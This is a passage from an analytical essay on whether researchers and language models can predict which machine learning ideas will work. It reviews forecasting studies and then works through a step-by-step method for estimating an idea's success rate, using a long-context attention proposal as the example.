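The pairs came from conference papers. A language model extracted the competing methods and their scores from each paper, then described each method without giving its results. It described baselines using the papers that introduced them, since authors tend to describe other people's methods briefly. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper's experiments, so that the test conditions would match. The winner was the method that did better on more benchmarks. Each pair had at least three benchmarks, and ties were removed. Students then checked the test pairs against the original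 papers. This left 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 older ones for training.

Wen's group trained GPT-4.1 on the older pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarizing earlier papers. This system picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs.

They compared the system with 25 researchers, five for each of five language-model topics, on 45 pairs they describe as a challenging subset. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), slightly worse than flipping a coin, while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The difference is only seven pairs, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time if the two sets of answers were independent.

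The experts had written 18.6 papers on average, and 68% had published on the topic they judged. But they spent about nine minutes on each pair, working from a written summary without running anything. A researcher choosing her next project may know the code, the data and what went wrong last time, and can spend days deciding. The 48.9% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well researchers choose among their own ideas.

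The experts also disagreed a great deal. On average, each one agreed with the majority of their group of five 75% of the time. Five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each vote helps to form the majority. A majority vote helps when each person knows a little and their errors differ, but these experts seem to have had little shared knowledge for the vote to bring out.

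Wen's group also found that the best experts on each topic, five people in all, were right 60% of the time. But the group used the same answers to choose these experts and to measure their accuracy, so the result isn't evidence that some experts can predict which ideas will work. If five people guessed by coin flip on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the most accurate would be right about 69% of the time.

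The pairs limit what the results can show. Most of the methods had already been published or were established enough to serve as baselines, so the obviously bad ideas had already been filtered out. The correct answer was whichever method the original paper reported as better, even if its advantage came from a badly tuned baseline. A system trained on thousands of papers could partly learn which methods papers tend to report as better. Wen and colleagues checked for shortcuts such as preferring newer or longer ideas and found only modest effects, but none of their checks involved re-running the experiments.

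They say that models without the extra training did no better than random guessing, but their scoring rule makes those models look worse than they were. Each model judged every pair of ideas twice, with the order swapped, and a pair counted as wrong if the two answers disagreed. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, not 50%, so a model that scored about 50% without the extra training may have had some skill.

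The system's most relevant test, run before the results were public, used 35 of the ideas that Si's participants had carried out. The system had to predict whether each new idea had beaten its baseline. With ties removed, it was right on 21 of 33, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues don't say how many of the 33 ideas beat their baselines. If 21 did, always predicting a win for the new idea would also have scored 63.6%.

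Even if the 64% accuracy on pairs is correct, it improves the success rate only modestly. Suppose 2% of ideas work, the figure Shazeer gave, and a judge picks one idea from each random pair. If only one of the two works, the judge picks it 64% of the time. The success rate of the chosen ideas is then 0.02² + 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.64, or about 2.5%, so a team needs about 39 tests per success instead of 50. A perfect judge of pairs would raise the rate to about 4%. To do much better, the team has to choose from larger groups, testing only one idea in ten or a hundred.

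### How large the change will be

Ranking pairs of ideas doesn't show how much each one will help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked newer models for numerical predictions. They started from working solutions to eight old machine learning competitions, such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes. Five models then saw the existing code, its score, the proposed change and the edited lines, and predicted the new score. Removing failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 ideas.

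| Model | Variation in outcomes explained (R²) | Direction correct | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

Bansal and colleagues estimate that with an R² of 0.49, the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would on average achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain (the square root of 0.49). That would make it a useful filter, but its accuracy varied a lot by task. Its R² was 0.94 for spotting toxic comments and 0.39 for classifying dog breeds. One dog-breed experiment made the penalty on large parameters in the initial classifier ten times as strong. Both Opus 5.5 and the model that proposed the change predicted that the score would drop substantially, but it clearly improved.

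The paper doesn't give an overall share of ideas that improved the score, but its breakdown implies about 43%. That isn't a natural success rate, because half of the ideas were meant to lower the score while looking like sensible proposals. Of the ideas meant to help, about 67% improved the score: 88% of Fable 5.1's, 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. About 19% of the ideas meant to do harm also improved it. The baselines were middling competition entries, which left plenty of room for improvement.

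This design probably made the direction easier to predict. Someone who could tell only which ideas were meant to do harm would be right about 74% of the time. Opus 5.5 did better, at 82%, but the two weakest models did worse.

A team using these models to decide what to test should shrink their predicted gains, even though Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. That conclusion comes from the slopes, which show how the predicted change rises with the actual one. For ideas with a large actual effect, Opus 5.5 predicted only about 61% of it on average. But a team sees the prediction first and needs to know how large the real change will be. Dividing R² by the slope gives the average real gain for each point of predicted gain, which is about 0.80 points for Opus 5.5 and 0.62 for Kimi K3. The two results are compatible because the models missed many of the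 largest effects and also predicted some that didn't happen.

Implementation mattered little in these experiments. When Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each built the same 66 ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result both times. The exceptions were mostly vague ideas that left choices to the programmer, and runs that one model cut short. Small, precisely described changes are therefore a fairly good test of whether anyone can predict which ideas will work, but predicting the effect of a new architecture on a large language model could be much harder.

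### Forecasts registered before the experiment

In the competition study, half of the ideas were meant to fail. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) instead asked AI agents for experiments worth doing. Six models read seven recent papers on language models and proposed 415 small experiments. For each one, the model set a numerical threshold the result had to pass, estimated the probability that it would, and ranked the experiment against the others in its set of five. Separate AI agents then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last.

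About 37% of the results passed their thresholds. The models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from using the other papers' pass rate as the forecast, so they contained some information. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five written plans, forecast about equally well. The proposing model's extra reading and searching had no measurable effect on its accuracy.

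The rankings were less useful. The top-ranked experiment passed its threshold 47% of the time, about 1.3 times the overall rate of 37%, and the bottom-ranked one passed 29% of the time. However, the models were ranking experiments by how much they were worth pursuing, and an experiment that is sure to pass may teach nothing. After seeing the results, three AI auditors chose the most valuable experiment in each set. The top-ranked experiment matched their choice 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. The experiment the model had written down first matched about as often as the top-ranked one.

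The thresholds also make the pass rate hard to compare between models. On one paper, several models tested essentially the same idea and all the results supported it. The experiments that required a difference of 5 percentage points passed, but one that required 8 did not. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set stricter statistical tests, and 25% of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52% for the two large Claude models.

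Many of the experiments checked a paper's claims instead of trying to improve a system, so 37% isn't a success rate for capability ideas. Kanke also used AI judges for every quality assessment and didn't have human researchers make the same forecasts.

A model may predict better when it can see how similar experiments turned out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models the earlier experiments from a research project and asked them to predict the score of another experiment in that project. Across 1,173 experiments, repeating the project's last score gave an average error of 0.61, measured relative to how much scores usually changed between experiments. Training and scoring noise alone would cause an error of at least 0.21. The best models closed about half the gap between these two errors.

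### Choosing well or testing often

Some people think good researchers succeed because they choose better ideas, using intuition built over years of experiments. Others think nobody can choose very well, so good researchers succeed by testing quickly and often. Shazeer's argument for trying a huge number of ideas reflects the second view, as does the essay "Touch reality as soon as possible".

We can't tell from a researcher's number of successes whether they are good at choosing ideas or fast at testing them. Someone who runs 200 tests a year with a 2% success rate gets four successes, and so does someone who runs 50 tests with an 8% success rate. Each ability also helps the other, because fast testing gives a researcher more results to learn from, and better choices leave more computation for further tests.

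Picking ideas in advance matters more when tests are expensive. If a test takes five minutes on one chip, an hour spent deciding whether to run it is wasted. If it takes a month on thousands of chips, even the modest filter described above, which cuts 50 tests per success to 39, could save a lot of money.

The results so far partly support both views. Reviewers and experts were poor at judging ideas from written descriptions, which favours testing. The newest models predicted the effects of small changes well enough to help choose among them, but no study here shows that anyone can do the same for large new ideas.

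*TasteVal* also compared whole research projects, in which models designed experiments on eight AI research problems and a separate AI agent wrote the code. It defines research taste by how much computation a researcher needs to reach a given score, so someone with twice the taste needs half as much. This includes skill at reading results as well as choosing ideas. The best model, Opus 5.5, showed 2.3 times the taste of the best human attempt on each problem, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37.

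Another test used a single agent to both design the experiments and write the code. It ran about three times as many training runs as the two-agent setup but did no better, scoring 0.80 against 0.84. This is only weak evidence against testing often, because both setups had the same total of 40 hours on one chip, so more runs meant less computation for each. The single agent also checked its score about half as often, and the coding agent in the two-agent setup used a lower reasoning setting.

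They also made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. It often wrote down a numerical prediction for each experiment and the conditions for stopping it early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, which would suggest that choosing carefully helps, but the 95% range was 0.86 to 2.18, so the improvement could be noise.

Some of what looks like taste may be skill at measurement. The strongest human participants in *TasteVal* first measured the noise between runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. In Prime Intellect's searches, nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, and skill at measurement separated the strong models from the weak ones.

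Testing the ideas that researchers reject would give better evidence. Each researcher would list and rank all her candidate ideas, and an independent team would then build her favourites and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which were which. If her favourites succeed no more often than the random sample, her success must come from something other than choosing ideas well. The experiment would also show whether well-known researchers choose better than beginners, especially if both ranked the same list.

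Another test would be to give a researcher enough computation to try more of her ideas. Suppose she has 200 ideas, of which 10 would work. If she can't tell which ones, the first 100 she tries should produce about five successes and the next 100 another five. If she has excellent taste and tries her favourites first, the first 100 might produce eight and the rest only two. A steep fall in the success rate as she works down her list would suggest good taste, as long as she doesn't use the early results to improve the later ideas.

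These experiments would have to be large, because successes are rare. If taste doubled the success rate from 2% to 4%, researchers would need to test about 1,140 chosen ideas and as many random ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it doubled the rate from 10% to 20%, they would need about 200 of each. When each test takes a person 100 hours, as in the study by Si and colleagues, even the smaller experiment would take about 40,000 hours. AI agents that build and run small experiments could make this practical, but only for ideas that can be tested at that scale.

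## Setting a success rate for a particular idea

A forecaster can estimate the chance that a new idea will work by starting with how often similar ideas have worked and then adjusting for what they know about this one. This is better than thinking hard about the idea, which is a poor guide to whether it will work. The procedure has six steps.

1. Name the standard of working, with a deadline.
2. Choose two or three reference classes and look up their success rates.
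3. Adjust for filters that the past cases had passed and the new idea has not.
4. Revise the estimate for expert opinion and pilot results, using odds.
5. State a range as well as a single figure.
6. Write the forecast down, and score it once the result is in.

One example is *What's the protocol for if a novice has ML ideas*, a question posted in January 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. The questioner, who had no practical experience of machine learning, had an idea for using few resources to lengthen a language model's context, the amount of text it can handle at once. They expected the idea to fail, but wanted to know what to do with it in case it didn't.

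According to one reply, many people had tried to make models handle long contexts more efficiently, and some of their proposals looked very plausible on paper, but very few had much effect. The questioner kept the details of the idea private, so an estimate has to rest almost entirely on how similar ideas have done.

### Two standards for the same idea

For the lower standard, a competent engineer adds the idea to a small model and gives it the same tuning budget as an established method. The idea works if, with equal compute, it scores higher than the established method on texts of 32,000 tokens by more than the variation between random seeds. The idea meets the higher standard if, within three years, a company releases a model that uses it. The company may have heard of the idea from the questioner or thought of it independently, because the forecast is only about the idea.

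The standard has to include the length of the text, because a forecast that a change will do no harm can be right at one length and badly wrong at another. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI company MiniMax with sliding-window attention, in which part of the model uses only nearby tokens. On a test of finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens, the sliding-window version and the ordinary one both scored 99. At 128,000 tokens, the ordinary version scored 90 and the sliding-window version scored 72.

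### From published methods to an outsider's idea

The controlled re-tests of Transformer changes are a natural first reference class. About 10% to 30% of the changes worked, depending on how strictly success was counted, and 15% is a reasonable figure for the lower standard.

A success rate can also come from a narrower class of ideas, such as methods for extending a model's context. In *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) used eight methods, some in several versions, to extend the context of one 7-billion-parameter model from 4,000 tokens to 32,000. The simplest was position interpolation, which squeezes the positions in a long text into the range the model was trained on. With that as the baseline, only one of the other seven methods did better at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a set of 13 tasks such as finding facts in long texts.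 It scored 59.4, and the baseline scored 57.7. On a simpler test of finding one sentence in a long document, four of the seven beat the baseline.

The four methods that approximate attention all scored lower on RULER than every exact method that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned. This supports the reply on LessWrong, but they used one training recipe throughout, which they say may have put some methods at a disadvantage. RULER scores also don't measure the computation that approximate methods are meant to save.

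One success in seven is 14%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 58%. A forecaster can combine the two classes by treating the broad class's 15% as 3 successes in 20, then adding the 1 success in 7 to get 4 in 27, or 15%. The forecaster chooses the 20 by judging how relevant the broad class is, and a larger number would give the long-context methods less influence.

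The remaining adjustments are easier in odds, the probability that the idea works divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by

(chance of seeing this evidence if the idea works) / (chance of seeing it if the idea doesn't).

The table applies this to the lower standard. Its last three rows are hypothetical because nobody reported showing the idea to an expert or running a pilot.

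| What the forecaster takes into account | Change to the odds | Basis | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | start at 3 to 17 | Re-tests, weighted by judgement | 15% |
| Nobody has selected the idea for publication | divide by 5 | Judgement | 3.4% |
| An outsider may not know what others have tried | divide by 2 | Judgement | 1.7% |
| An expert reads the idea and likes it | multiply by 1.5 | Judgement | 2.6% |
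| A quick pilot then succeeds | multiply by 6 | Judgement | 14% |
| Or the pilot fails | multiply by 0.44 | Judgement | 1.2% |

The expert's approval raises the estimate only slightly because experts showed little skill at judging ideas from a description in the studies. A factor of 1.5 would be right for someone who likes 60% of the ideas that work and 40% of those that don't. The factors for the pilot assume that a quick, rough test detects 60% of working ideas and passes 10% of the others by luck. A careful test should have a larger factor, such as the 16 used earlier for a laboratory.

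The reply on LessWrong should not lower the estimate any further, because that would count the same evidence twice. The commenter hadn't seen the idea, so the remark was about proposals of this type in general, which the starting rate already covers.

Without an expert or a pilot, the estimate is 1.7%. The most pessimistic reasonable inputs (a 10% rate for published methods, with the odds divided by 10 and then by 3) give 0.4%. The most optimistic (a 30% rate, with the odds divided by 2 and no penalty for being an outsider) give 18%. The three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so a range of 1% to 8% seems fair, though this is also a judgement.

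For the higher standard, the forecaster also needs the chance that an idea with a real gain on a small model ends up in a released model. A judgement of 10% (range 3% to 25%) gives an overall chance of 0.17%, or about 1 in 600, with a combined range of 0.03% to 2%.

### Checking the reply against later models

The 10% depends partly on whether the reply still holds. According to it, very few proposals had mattered, and the useful ones, mostly caching methods that left the structure of attention alone, made models cheaper to run but not much cheaper to train. Developers trained on fairly short texts and lengthened the context afterwards.

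The claim about structure is now out of date, because a model with a plainly different attention structure has been released. While a model writes, it stores numbers for each earlier token in a cache, which grows with the text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that merge neighbouring entries in this cache. In some layers, each new token attends to only a selection of the merged entries. With a million tokens of context, the larger model needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor and a cache 10% as large. These are the company's own figures, and some of the saving comes from lower-precision arithmetic.

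The claim about training held up for longer. DeepSeek started training its V4 models on sequences of 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million, which is consistent with the reply. But the company trained a later model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), with sparse attention from the start, on sequences of 64,000 tokens.

MiniMax also changed course. MiniMax (2025) wrote in October that it had kept full attention in its M2 model because kinds of attention that use less compute could not yet definitively beat it in a production system. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) then introduced a mechanism in which a small extra component selects blocks of earlier text and the main attention processes only those blocks.

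None of this disproves the claim that very few proposals mattered. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 model releases from 14 families and found that attention designs were becoming more varied. But a list of adopted designs leaves out the proposals that nobody adopted, so we can't calculate a success rate from it.

The newer models show that companies are willing to change attention, which makes adoption more likely than it seemed in January 2024, but they are also a much harder baseline to beat. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million raises the computation per generated token by only a quarter, so an idea that removed all of that increase would save at most a fifth of the computation at a million tokens (0.25 / 1.25). The main part of the cache takes 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes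 for a million tokens. A forecaster with only the reply might have put the chance of adoption at 5%. This section uses 10%, on the assumption that the companies' willingness to change attention outweighs the stronger baseline.

### Multiplying the steps

A second way to estimate the success rate is to break success into steps and multiply their probabilities. An idea that must pass five steps has a 17% chance of success if each step has a 70% chance (0.7⁵), and a 3% chance if each has a 50% chance. So an idea can be likely to pass each step but unlikely to pass them all.

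The long-context idea would have to pass roughly these five steps to enter a released model. Each figure is a judgement made on the assumption that the idea has passed the steps above it.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| No existing method already gives the same gain | 50% |
| It beats the baseline on a small model | 10% |
| The gain survives in a large model with long texts | 40% |
| It saves time or money in a real serving system | 40% |
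| A company chooses it over its rivals | 40% |

The product is 0.32%, about twice the 0.17% from the first route. For the lower standard, the first two steps alone give 5%, compared with 1.7% from the first route. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because the same person made both sets of judgements.

MiniMax's experience shows why the later steps should get such low figures. Sun's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* reports that small MiniMax models that mixed efficient and full attention looked as good as full-attention models on the standard benchmarks of the time. At a larger scale, the mixed models were clearly weaker at multi-step reasoning. The team then designed tests for this weakness and improved the mixed model until it seemed to match full attention on them, but didn't know whether those tests would still be informative at an even larger scale.

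Serving the model can cause further problems. Sun says that linear attention, one of the kinds that take less compute, should in theory become more efficient than full attention once the text reaches a few thousand tokens. In practice, it was more sensitive to low-precision numbers. It also had to work with prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation when a new request begins with the same text, and with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Sun expected all three problems to be solvable.

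Multiplying the average pass rates of each step gives the wrong success rate if the steps aren't independent. Suppose that half of all ideas are robust and pass each of five steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step only 10% of the time. The average pass rate at each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages predicts that about 3% of ideas will pass all five. In fact about 30% will, nearly all of them robust. An idea that has passed two steps is probably robust, so its chance of passing the third is much higher than 50%. A forecaster can avoid this error by estimating the chance of passing each step given that the idea has passed the earlier ones.

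Splitting the steps more finely also tends to lower the estimate. If someone gives each of five steps a 70% chance, the product is 17%. If they divide each step in two and give every half-step 70%, the product falls to 3%, although the idea hasn't changed. To be consistent, each half-step would need a chance of about 84%, the square root of 0.7. People are reluctant to assign many high probabilities in a row, so a list with many steps will usually give too low an estimate.

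Multiplication also treats every failed step as final, but researchers often fix an idea and try again. MiniMax's sliding windows failed in a model that had already learned, early in its training, to retrieve information from across the whole text, and further training could hardly change that. A model trained with windows from the start might have done better, and Sun advised interested readers to study models from other developers, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma.

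### Learning from a team's own record

A team that tests ideas regularly can gradually replace other people's success rates with its own. It first decides how many cases its starting estimate is worth. If it starts at 2% and trusts that figure about as much as it would trust 50 results of its own, the estimate counts as 1 success in 50. The team then adds its real results:

new estimate = (prior successes + observed successes) / (prior cases + observed cases).

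If a team starts with an estimate of 2%, counted as 1 success in 50 ideas, and 3 of its first 40 ideas work, the new estimate is (1 + 3) / (50 + 40), or 4.4%. The team's record alone gives 7.5%, but 40 ideas are too few to justify abandoning the starting estimate. Even the combined estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 1.2% to 9.5%. If the team trusted its 2% more and counted it as 5 successes in 250, the new estimate would be only 2.8%.

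The 40 ideas have to be comparable with the next one. The team should have judged them by the same standard, and it should count a success only if the result repeats with new seeds, because lucky results would inflate the rate. It should also keep separate records for very different kinds of ideas. Otherwise, frequent successes from tuning settings will make new architectures look more promising than they are.

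The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities, even when one is many times larger than the other. Suppose one forecaster gives an idea a 2% chance, another gives it 0.2%, and the idea works. Their Brier scores are 0.960 and 0.996, although the second forecaster gave the success a tenth of the probability, a difference that matters for decisions. The logarithmic score, −ln(probability given to what happened), separates them much better, at 3.9 and 6.2 (lower is again better).

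A single result can't show whether a 2% forecast was right, since the idea will probably fail either way. The forecaster should instead check the success rate across ideas that got similar estimates. If the forecasts were right, about two of 100 independent ideas rated at 2% should work, and the chance of six or more working would be only about 1.5%. Six or more successes would therefore be a good reason to raise future estimates.

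### How many ideas to test

If each idea has a probability p of working and the ideas are independent, the number needed for a chance c of at least one success is

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Success rate | Ideas for an even chance of a success | Ideas for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 4.4% | 16 | 51 |
| 2% | 35 | 114 |
| 0.2% | 347 | 1,151 |

A team needs more ideas if its ideas are related. If they come in groups of five that rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, 35 ideas have the same chance of including a success as seven independent ones. At a 2% success rate, that chance is 13%, compared with 50% for 35 independent ideas, and the team needs 175 ideas to reach 50%.

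Uncertainty about the success rate has a similar effect. Suppose the 2% is an average, and the true rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5%. The 114 ideas then have a 71% chance of including at least one success instead of 90%, because at the lower rate even a long series of tests can easily produce no successes.

Jeff Dean suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that researchers could vet 100,000 ideas on a problem at a thousandth of full scale, then scale up the promising ones. If a thousandth of the scale means a thousandth of the computation, the first round would use as much computation as 100 full-sized runs. Dean said Google's researchers already work in a similar way, dropping ideas that fail at small scale, trying the rest at medium and then larger scale, and adding a collection of the survivors to the final recipe. He hoped that a more automated search could do this 100 times faster.

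If 2% of the ideas worked and the small test were as accurate as the one in the earlier laboratory example, 1,600 working ideas and 4,900 useless ones would pass. Repeating the test on all 6,500 at a hundredth of full scale would take as much compute as another 65 full-sized runs. A large laboratory could run the first round, but it would need about two thirds as much compute again for a second round to learn which successes to trust.

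The success rate would almost certainly not stay at 2% over so many ideas. If 1,600 improvements each saved 0.5% of the computation and combined perfectly, the final system would need about 1/3,000 as much. Many of the improvements would have to be versions of one another or remove the same waste. A team working through a very long list should expect a smaller share of its later ideas to add anything useful.

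In the same interview, Shazeer raised a different limit, which is that experiments at the largest scale don't get faster and a laboratory still runs each only once. He also said everyone seems to want to run their experiment at maximum scale, which he called "a human problem". Dean's plan would need researchers to accept that most of their ideas will never get a large run.

### What the number leaves open

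A team can use an estimated success rate to decide whether a particular test is worth running. Suppose a pilot takes one day of computation and a working idea would save 200 days. The break-even success rate is then 0.5%. At 1.7%, the pilot would save an average of 3.4 days for the one day it takes, so the team should run it, even though the idea will probably fail. The team should also run it at 1%, but not at 0.4%. A rough estimate can therefore be enough to decide, as long as most of its range lies on one side of the break-even point.

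The success rate doesn't determine how fast a field progresses, because some ideas help far more than others. Suppose two teams each test 100 ideas. In the first team, 20 ideas succeed and each cuts the computation needed by 1%, for a total reduction of 18%. In the second, only two succeed, but one halves the computation and the other cuts it by 10%, for a total reduction of 55%. The second team makes much more progress with a tenth of the success rate. Language models seem to have improved more like the second team, since Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains they studied to two changes.

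The number also isn't enough to answer the LessWrong question of whether to share the idea, which depends on how large the effect would be and whether someone else would soon think of the idea anyway. The questioner suggested that experienced researchers would probably also think of an idea that a beginner could. If the idea has a 0.2% chance of reaching a released model, and there is a 10% chance that nobody else would find it in time, the chance that sharing it makes the difference is about 1 in 5,000. Whether that is low enough depends on the harm the questioner has in mind. According to the reply, a longer context would mainly make models cheaper to run, a fairly small gain in capability, and the questioner said this resolved the worry for that idea.

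### Objections to putting a number on an idea

A success rate describes a source of ideas, such as a laboratory's project list or an agent's log, just as a defect rate describes a factory. A forecaster therefore doesn't need to count all possible ideas. The objection that the fraction is undefined because nobody can count ideas is correct about that larger set, since anyone can turn one idea into a thousand by changing a setting slightly each time, and nothing determines which of the thousand to count.

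Counting ideas and counting runs give different success rates, but they can lead to the same decision. If ten of 200 ideas work and each idea took five runs, the team needs 100 runs per success whichever way it counts. Errors arise only when someone applies a rate per idea to a number of runs, or a rate per run to a number of ideas.

A more serious objection is that the answer depends on the reference class, so someone who wants a particular answer can usually find a class that gives it. The questioner's idea is a change to the Transformer, a long-context method, an amateur's proposal and an untested new idea. The rates for the first two classes were about 15%. In Prime Intellect's novelty round, none of the agents' untested new ideas worked, although those concerned optimizers. Nobody seems to have measured a rate for amateurs.

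Choosing the classes before looking at their rates removes the temptation to pick them for their rates, but a forecaster must still decide how broad they should be. Narrow classes resemble the new idea more closely but contain few cases, while broad ones contain many cases that may not be relevant. No formula finds the right balance, but a forecaster can report how much the answer changes from one reasonable choice to another. For the long-context idea, the answer ranges from 0.4% to 18%, and every figure in that range means that the idea will probably fail. If a decision depends on which figure is right, a small pilot experiment will help more than further argument about classes.

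The starting class also matters less as results come in. Suppose two teams start with estimates of 1 in 50 and 10 in 50, and each then sees 3 successes in 40. Their new estimates are 4.4% and 14.4%. After 30 successes in 400, they would be 6.9% and 8.9%. A team that tests hundreds of ideas can therefore largely correct a poor choice of starting class, but someone with a single idea never gets enough results to do so.

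The last objection is that past rates don't apply to a new kind of idea or to an automated researcher. The long-context example gives this some support. The pattern in the reply, that the useful methods left attention's structure unchanged, stopped holding within about two and a half years, partly because the need changed. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the pressure to cut costs comes from AI agents, which work on long tasks and read enormous amounts of text. An idea that nobody needed in early 2024 could have become valuable by 2026 without changing.

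This is a reason to trust old rates less, not to assume that the new rate is higher. A team can give its starting estimate less weight, for instance by counting 2% as 0.2 successes in 10 instead of 1 in 50. Three successes in 40 would then raise the estimate to 6.4% instead of 4.4%.

An automated researcher may well have a lower success rate than a human team and still find more ideas that work. Suppose a team with 1,000 ideas can test only its favourite 50, and four work, a rate of 8%. An agent that tests all 1,000 finds those four and another 11 among the rest. Its success rate is only 1.5%, but it has nearly four times as many successes.
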